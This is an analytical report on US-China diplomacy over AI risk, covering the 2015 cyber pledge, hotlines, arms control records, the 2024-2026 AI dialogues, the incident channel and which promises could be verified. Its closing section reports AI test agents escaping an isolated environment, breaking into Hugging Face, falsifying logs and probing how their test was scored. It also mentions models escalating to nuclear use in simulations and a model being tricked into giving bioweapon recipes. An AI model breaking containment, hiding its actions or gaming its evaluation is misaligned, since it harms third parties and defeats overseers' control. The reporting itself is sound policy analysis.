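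Some of the suspensions were narrower than they sounded. In 2010 China still let an American carrier visit Hong Kong, and its officers continued to discuss missing American servicemen. China can continue low-profile work while protesting publicly, which is mildly encouraging for a technical channel.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI understanding is the cyber understanding that Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. According to the White House text, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, and set up regular talks between ministers and a hotline for problems with those requests.

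The promise did not cover ordinary spying between governments. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen personnel records on more than 21 million people. The promise would not have forbidden this theft, and the US government did not want it to, because American agencies also spy on foreign governments.

Beijing accepted the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and the companies that profited from the hacking. In late August the *Washington Post* reported that sanctions on Chinese firms were close. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter before the summit.

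In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye still found 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had detected attempted intrusions against American technology and drug companies within days of the summit.

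The understanding alone can't easily explain the decline, because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's promise. FireEye suggested that the indictments, public exposure of Chinese hackers and the threat of sanctions had all contributed, along with changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose hacking units came under a new command at the end of 2015, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit.

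Part of the measured fall in intrusions may also have come from hackers becoming harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and it thought the remaining operations were more focused. Much of the hacking seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were generally more careful.

American officials later concluded that China was breaking the 2015 agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond its limits. The next month the Justice Department indicted two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, in a campaign dating back to about 2014. The department said the hacking violated the agreement, but China denied it.

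The understanding probably had some effect for a year or two. Joyce himself had seen a drop, and some Chinese groups stopped attacking American companies. But the United States had obtained the promise by threatening sanctions, and that threat became less immediate after the summit. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose.

Compliance was hard to judge even when someone caught a hacker, because the promise forbade theft only for commercial purposes. Stolen jet engine designs, for example, could help either an air force or an airliner manufacturer. An AI understanding that depended on a government's intent would have the same weakness.

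### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines and openness

Chinese officials tend to see rules for safe encounters as permission for American patrols. They have compared the rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Safer encounters would let the United States keep its planes and ships near China at lower risk, whereas an occasional scare might persuade it to stay away. Kurt Campbell, who has handled Asia policy at the Pentagon and the State Department, wrote in 2014 that Washington wanted to prevent crises but Beijing wanted to limit American operations.

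A weaker power also has something to gain from ambiguity. Campbell argued that the United States deters its rivals by displaying its strength, while China does so by leaving them uncertain. The Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, argued in 1999 that, from China's point of view, revealing its strengths and weaknesses to the only superpower would be "ludicrous". These are American readings of Chinese motives, but they are compatible with the Chinese military scholar Chen Zhou's explanation in 2011 that Western armies expect openness to create trust, while China's expects trust to come first.

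These views better explain a lack of interest in regular talks than a refusal to answer the phone. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, gives three reasons for the refusal.

- Officials below the top leadership have little freedom to speak to Americans on their own.
- Talking about safety can look like acceptance of American operations near China.
- Chinese military doctrine treats a crisis that cannot be avoided as something to exploit, so taking a call early may look like giving way.

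China's reluctance to answer hotlines predates its hotlines with the United States. In March 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet Premier Kosygin tried to telephone Beijing on a direct line. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. That autumn, as Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike, Kosygin flew to Beijing and met Premier Zhou Enlai at the airport. The two governments opened border talks in October.

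China also objects to limits that would preserve an American lead. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. A freeze on both sides would leave China with a much smaller arsenal, and detailed inspections could help an enemy locate its weapons. Some of China's position is surely convenient, because it lets Beijing keep building. But the Soviet Union, which was behind in the 1960s, also rejected limits until it had caught up.

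### Does China keep its arms control promises?

McGuire, who led work on AI and China at the White House under Biden, is much more pessimistic in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union and helped bring it down. He also says that China complies poorly with the commitments it makes, but gives no examples.

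Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also expect China to cheat. Their evidence on China comes from trade agreements, and their arms control cases are the Soviet Union and Germany after the First World War. They think China is eager for limits on AI because it would ignore them while the United States obeyed. McGuire, by contrast, thinks China would refuse any limit that slowed its progress.

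China's own arms control record is mixed.

| Commitment | What China accepted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Border agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, 1996–1997 | Limits on troops near the border, with inspections | No major public dispute |
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1996 | No test explosions | No large tests since, but American accusations of small ones |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | No chemical weapons, and international inspections | Hundreds of inspections, with American doubts about some research |
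| Launch notices to Russia, 2009 | Advance warning of some missile and space launches | Renewed in 2020 |
| Border agreements with India, 1993 and 1996 | Restraint along the disputed border | Largely held until 2020 |
| Missile export pledges, 1992–2000 | Limits on sales of missiles and their parts | Repeated American sanctions on Chinese firms |

The border agreements between India and China broke down seriously but not completely. India accused China of massing troops in breach of the agreements, and in June 2020 a fight with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The 1996 agreement forbade firing guns near the line, and India's foreign minister cited it to explain why Indian troops had not used their guns.

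McGuire's claim about compliance is therefore too broad. China seems to have kept its agreement with Russia and the Central Asian states, where both sides wanted quiet borders and could inspect each other. Its record is worst on missile exports and commercial hacking. In both cases, it made promises to Washington under threat of sanctions, companies or agencies gained from breaking them, and Beijing could deny responsibility.

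The claim that China sees arms control as a struggle is easier to accept, but it does not show that China will cheat. Laird and Packard also supported the ABM Treaty partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, and the United States kept that treaty for 30 years. A government with this attitude will examine closely what it would give up under each term. McGuire himself favours a dialogue limited to safety, combined with tighter controls on chip exports.

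McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders have had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis from which to learn caution. The nuclear scare of 1969 partly contradicts him, although few people now in power in Beijing would have learned from it directly.

### What to expect in a Taiwan crisis

A confrontation over Taiwan would combine most of the conditions in which China has refused to talk. Beijing would blame Washington for the crisis, want Washington to worry, and need its own top leaders to agree on any reply. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. A similar delay could make a hotline useless if ships were already exchanging fire.

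At least one case is encouraging. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021. Li took both calls. Unlike Austin in 2023, Milley called before any clash had occurred and offered reassurance that China had reason to want. Washington had also noticed China's fear, whereas it had missed Soviet fear during Able Archer.

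Kelly and colleagues may be right that regular contact would make the AI incident channel more useful, but the defence link shows that regular contact isn't enough. Chinese staff answered the test calls for years, and their leaders still declined the important call. If an AI system caused damage during a Taiwan crisis, Washington should expect a late reply or none. It could still send a written account of the incident and the US response, which Chinese leaders could read without agreeing to talk.

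## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Washington and Beijing have made several commitments on AI, none of them in a treaty. In 2024, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication line for AI incidents, in separate lists with nearly matching wording. The line is the newest channel between them, and it was not yet working in mid-November. A broader assurance about military AI came out of the Shenzhen meeting that month, but the public knows of it only from an American official's account.

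### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese government described the meeting as an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange on the risks of AI, its governance and its use for economic and social development, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). In their separate accounts, the US said it had raised concern about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides produced no joint statement, joint project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They held no second round before Biden left office.

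The choice of delegates may help explain why the talks stalled. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese list of participants. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Two technology specialists, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, led the American side. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as part of its wider relations with Washington, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange on AI safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also connects the stall to who attended, and recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts.

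This is probably only part of the explanation, because China also sent people from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Beijing used the talks to complain about US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The American delegates had not come to negotiate over the restrictions, and different delegates would have faced the same disagreement.

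### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, but the leaders did not sign a document.

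The pledge covers only the final decision to launch. Either country could still use AI to read warning data, choose targets or advise a leader on whether to launch. A president who had five minutes and a single AI-written recommendation would still comply with the pledge if he made the decision himself. The two governments announced no way of checking compliance and no further talks on the subject.

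The Lima statement also required little new from Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. There is no public evidence that China was planning to let a computer order a launch, so each side may have promised only what it already intended. The statement's main value was to show that China would accept a specific sentence about AI and nuclear weapons after years of avoiding detailed nuclear talks with the United States.

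### The unofficial talks

Experts without authority to negotiate discussed these subjects in "Track II" talks before officials took them up, and continued after Geneva. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds one long-running series with American specialists. Its interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, describes a plan for a working group that would review typical military uses of AI, look for risk factors and design emergency procedures.

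By the thirteenth round, the participants were working from the Lima statement. They discussed AI and nuclear weapons, tried to agree on what "loss of control" means, and held exercises on non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. A shared definition matters because Chinese and American officials cannot report a "loss of control" to each other if they use the phrase for different events.

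Researchers also looked for subjects on which the governments might agree. In CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a translated article on what the official talks could cover, Tsinghua scholars expected more progress on crime, terrorism and social problems than on military AI. Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries and found shared concern about whether AI systems are reliable and transparent. Similar wording in policy documents is fairly weak evidence that two governments would accept the same obligation. The Tsinghua scholars seem to have been right about crime and terrorism, which became a shared concern in the official talks of 2026.

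It is hard to tell how much these meetings influenced the governments. They probably gave officials some ready-made ideas and a few people on the other side who understood them.

### Busan and Beijing, 2025–2026

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the outcome as a trade deal in which China would lift controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and end its retaliation against American chip companies. The fact sheet listed nothing on AI safety. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud and infectious disease.

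An unofficial dialogue on the digital economy ended the same day. Its participants concluded that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", in a text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). The presidents made no comparable statement at Busan.

Washington and Beijing committed to official talks on AI in May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

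Guo gave no agenda, date or list of participants. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford, describes the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. The two governments had also agreed in 2023 to talk about AI, and met once afterward.

### The announcements of September 2026

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry described it as the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according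 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Both are economic officials, so the new dialogue has not obviously solved the problem that MacCarthy and Schonander saw in Geneva. But its leaders are more senior, and it uses a channel that both governments need for other business, which makes it less likely that either will forget about it. However, a breakdown in the trade talks could also end the AI talks.

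Xi then visited Washington. The White House published its list of outcomes late on Friday 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the passages on AI from both lists.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
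| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

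The sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. The difference between "by" and "in" November is trivial unless the meeting is late. In both lists, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views, so neither government committed to negotiating limits or even reaching conclusions. In both versions, the governments also agreed to establish the incident channel but set no date for it.

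The main disagreement was over the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the two presidents agreed on it. But the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which was a polite way to avoid adopting it.

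The dispute over terms is mostly harmless because American officials use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean all AI. But it could cause trouble later because researchers use the word for systems far beyond human ability, and no such system is known to exist. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that an "SI incident" has to involve such a system. Agreeing that "AI" and "SI" mean the same thing would remove this excuse.

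The two governments also stressed different benefits, though neither would have to give up its own purpose to attend. American officials talked mainly about warnings and accidents. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That fits a long-standing Chinese interest in getting technology and investment, as well as safety, from such talks.

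### What the September terms leave undefined

Neither government has publicly explained how the incident channel would work. Four basic terms are missing.

- What counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that the announcement did not make clear which events would be serious enough. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network by itself would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether criminals using a freely available Chinese or American model would.
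- Who answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. It could go to the finance officials who negotiated it, to the armed forces or to a technical agency.
- How fast. Neither list sets a deadline for sending a warning or replying to one.
- What the sender discloses. A government might give only the time and place of an incident, or it might identify the model, the company and the weakness that caused the failure.

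Some earlier agreements were more precise. The 1971 accidents agreement between Washington and Moscow named the kinds of event each side had to report, and the 2008 US-China defence telephone link gave each side 48 hours to answer a request. Yet neither worked well when it mattered most. An incident channel without such terms would let each government decide after an accident whether it had promised to report that kind of event.

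The gaps are unsurprising in an agreement that went from a proposal in Manhattan to a presidential announcement in less than a week. The governments might settle the details privately, since publishing the thresholds for a warning could show outsiders which attacks would go unreported. But by 16 November there was little sign that they had. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

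### Before Shenzhen

At a dinner in New York on 10 November for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent set out what the United States wanted from the next talks. According to a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said that Trump had directed the new dialogue and that the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He presented the talks as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

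Bessent also hoped to exchange practices for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described this part of the agenda as how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that further talks would deal with misuse. The September lists had not mentioned testing. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation and careful handling of differences, but the reported parts of his speech did not address Bessent's two proposals.

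The United States was tightening its technology policy towards China at the same time. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint work against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power on chips they cannot buy.

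According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he prepared the dialogue. Four days before the rule, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

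Beijing complained but did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting. This is a small sign that the AI talks can survive pressure over chips, much as Brezhnev received Nixon in 1972 after the United States mined Haiphong harbor. But Xi was also hosting the APEC summit, and cancelling would have spoiled his own event. Chinese companies were also ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip the United States would license for sale to them, so Beijing may have thought it had less to lose from American controls than before.

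### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and both leaders' published remarks on AI were general. Xi said the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters that safeguards, at least minimal ones, would be good. When the reporters asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

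Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins". The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November dealt with nuclear risks.

### Bessent's account of the military assurance

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents agreed that people must always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he said later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without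 a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and software then chooses each target and fires without human approval. The campaign breaks the first rule, because no human took part in choosing targets. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether one strike counts as a "major military action". It complies with the third, because a human launched the operation.

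The first rule, taken literally, would also forbid weapons that warships have carried for decades. Some naval guns can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The United States is very unlikely to have promised to switch them off. So Bessent probably meant something closer to his last version, which is the least demanding.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same difficulty, asking whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, welcomed the reported agreement but told VOA that the limits needed to be clear. He said China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than an opponent. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation even when the decision was formally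 theirs. The American armed forces face a similar temptation. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but not limits on military systems. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received no reply by publication. By early December, no Chinese official had publicly confirmed Bessent's version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

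China may have stayed silent because Xi accepted the rule in conversation but did not want to publish a limit on his own forces. Or Xi may have said only that AI should stay under human control, and Bessent turned this into a rule about military operations. Bessent travelled to Asia with Trump, so he was well placed to know what the presidents said. But he was also presenting the results of the trip on American television, and Trump's remark about definitions makes a carefully worded agreement unlikely. It seems reasonable to believe that the two leaders expressed a shared attitude, but much less safe to assume that Xi accepted a commitment.

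The two sides could later disagree about what was said, as with Arthur Dean's spoken offer on nuclear test inspections in 1962. If an American official accused China of breaking the Shenzhen assurance, Beijing could reply that it had never given one.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major" military actions of any kind, in Bessent's account |
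| American record | White House summary | A television interview |
| Chinese record | The same point in the official summary | A general line on keeping AI under human control |
| Means of checking | None announced | None announced |

The Lima pledge is therefore the stronger commitment, although it covers much less. Launching a nuclear weapon would surely be a major military action, so the Shenzhen assurance, if both governments accepted it, would include the Lima pledge. Bessent did not describe the assurance as a renewal of the pledge, and the September passages on AI do not mention Lima. Xi is still in office, but it is unclear whether Trump considers himself bound by what Biden agreed to.

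### The position in early December

On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that Washington and Beijing had formally confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said their teams had been settling the agenda and participants, in person and online. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave the date only as November.

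By early December, no one had reported that the meeting took place. It may have been delayed, or officials may have met without publicity, as the American and Soviet navies often did. If it was delayed, the governments missed the only deadline they had set. No one had announced that the incident channel had started working, either.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. Their Busan trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington already accuses Beijing of failing to ease rare earth supplies as it promised in the truce, and the officials who must settle that dispute also run the AI talks.

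## Which AI risks could an understanding cover, and could compliance be checked?

Officials in Washington and Beijing have raised five subjects for an understanding on AI: human control of nuclear weapons, human involvement in other military action, warnings of serious incidents, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and methods for testing new models. Some researchers and company leaders also want limits on how fast or how far frontier models advance. The easiest promises to keep would be those where cheating brings little gain, the other side would soon notice it, and checking does not expose other secrets.

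### How AI differs from missiles

Missile agreements limited objects that satellites or inspectors could count. It is much harder to count algorithms, or to discover everything that one of them can do, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Inspectors who watched a missile burn under the INF Treaty knew it was gone, but watching someone delete a file would prove little, because they could have another copy. Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, also publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model after that.

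Governments owned the missiles they negotiated about, but in the United States competing private companies build the frontier models, so Washington can promise only what it can make those companies do. The models also have far more civilian uses than a missile. Sullivan thinks the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward, whereas the same AI model can advance medical research or help someone kill.

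AI also changes faster than missiles did. A missile stayed in service for decades, so a rule written for one type stayed useful. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may have changed by the time negotiators finish. An AI agent can also do damage in minutes, while the US-China defence telephone link allows 48 hours to answer a request for a call.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects and fairly hard to make, so most proposals for checking limits on AI focus on hardware.

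### Promises about military AI

A government that let a computer order a nuclear launch would gain very little. It might retaliate a few minutes sooner, but a false alarm could start a war that destroyed it too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, and even then officers in a bunker seem to have had to take the last step. So each side has its own reasons to keep the pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

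Neither side could tell whether the other was keeping the pledge. To check, inspectors would have to examine the software of the other country's nuclear command system, and what they learned could help their own country disable it. Although the pledge rests on self-interest, Sullivan recalls that it took more than a year to negotiate, because China was sceptical of American proposals and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

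The pledge also covers only the last step of a process that, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, involves many linked systems and may have only minutes to work. Fujimoto and Benz add that the Pentagon's plan for a shared command network includes nuclear command, so software built for conventional war could shape what a president sees. They also cite simulations in which five commercial language models, playing national leaders, tended to escalate and on rare occasions used nuclear weapons. The models are now old and the games were artificial, but the result gives both governments reason to be careful about taking advice from AI as well as giving it control.

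Kimball (2026) proposes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that nuclear-armed states discuss automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants their militaries to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and accept independent audits. The reports seem feasible, since each government would choose what to include, but audits would face the same objection as inspections.

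A country would gain much more by cheating on a rule about ordinary military action. A drone that chooses its own targets does not have to wait for an operator, and it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. From outside, it looks the same as a drone whose operator approves each shot. Records of who approved each strike could show the difference, but they would reveal tactics, and the side that kept them could alter them.

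Bessent's least demanding version of the Shenzhen assurance is that a human must launch any major operation. No government wants software to start its wars, so this promise would be easy to keep but would change little.

Rules about visible conduct would be easier to check. Ruhl suggested in 2024 that the two countries could notify each other before deploying new military systems that use AI. He gave the example that if an American autonomous craft malfunctioned in the South China Sea, the US military might want to tell China that its behavior was unintended. The two sides could also agree to keep armed autonomous vessels a set distance from each other's ships, and crews could see whether the vessels complied. The US Navy may dislike this idea, since American negotiators resisted fixed distances in the 1972 naval agreement.

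### Warnings, misuse and testing

A government that hides an AI accident avoids embarrassment and protects its companies, but it seldom gains a lasting advantage. If the accident reaches the other country's networks, officials there will often see the effects, though they may not know whose system caused them. They probably would not learn of an accident that stayed inside a laboratory. A government would not report an attack it had ordered, so a duty to notify the other country makes sense mainly for accidents and crimes by private groups.

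Neither government wants terrorists to get help from AI with biological weapons. If either cheated on a promise to prevent this, it would probably do so by enforcing the rules laxly, because safeguards cost money and a ban on publishing dangerous models would hurt companies that win customers by releasing their model weights for free.

Each side could check the other's released models without inspectors. American specialists can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, and Chinese specialists can test an American one as ordinary customers. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that US security companies have said people can trick the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, into giving recipes for biological weapons. Such tests reveal no secrets, but they come too late if anyone can already download the model. They also could not show whether criminals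 had stolen an unreleased model.

It is harder to agree on which models are too dangerous. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research organisation, compares the problem with the Missile Technology Control Regime, which defines the missiles it restricts by range and payload. He argues that nobody understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last, and that governments should add to the Biological Weapons Convention instead. He thinks AI makes weapons easier to design but not to use. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, however, says AI could also help attackers spread a pathogen, which is normally a major obstacle. Lewis is right that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but the two governments could still agree on a set of tests and revise it every few months.

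Exchanging general testing methods carries little risk, because they reveal little. A detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons is more sensitive, because the questions may hint at how to make one, and a company that knows them can train its model to pass. Each side can try the other's methods on its own models to see whether they work, but it cannot know what the other has held back. An exchange would also not oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

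Checking test results is harder than sharing test methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors must be sure they are testing the model the company actually uses, while the company must be sure the inspectors cannot steal it. Some chips can run a test inside a protected area that neither side can read. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined government, and they consider the science of testing immature.

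Limits on training are the most demanding subject, because a government may believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

The table runs from promises that almost enforce themselves to those that depend on intrusive checks. The order is a matter of judgement.

| Subject | Gain from cheating | Would the other side notice? | What a check would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision to launch nuclear weapons | Very small, and dangerous to the cheater | No | Nuclear command systems, so neither side would allow it |
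| Exchange of testing methods | Small | Partly, by trying the methods | Little, unless the tests describe weapons |
| Notice of serious incidents | Usually small | Often, if the effects cross the border | Sometimes a model's weakness |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Moderate: lower costs and more users | Yes for released models, not for stolen ones | Almost nothing for released models |
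| Human involvement in other military action | Large in a war | Rarely | Weapons software and tactics |
| Limits on frontier training | Possibly decisive | Only with close monitoring | The most valuable work of companies and armies |

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows about early reports

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to hide their activity.

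Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of August, OpenAI published a technical report and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

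If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could have told Beijing different things at different times.

| Date | What a warning could have said | What it could not have said |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | An intruder had entered a company's systems, with some technical details | Whose agents were responsible |
| By 20 July | The agents probably belonged to OpenAI, which was trying to contain them | How many took part, or why |
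| Late August | How the agents coordinated and what they were probably after | Much with certainty about their motives |

An early denial would have been the most dangerous message. Before 20 July, an American official could have said in good faith that no US company was involved, and Beijing would later have had reason to call the statement a lie. The honest first message would have been that Washington did not know and was asking its companies.

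When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards rejected the real attack commands it needed them to examine. The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The two governments could arrange in advance for approved investigators to use models without those restrictions.

Agents have already crossed a border. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health data.

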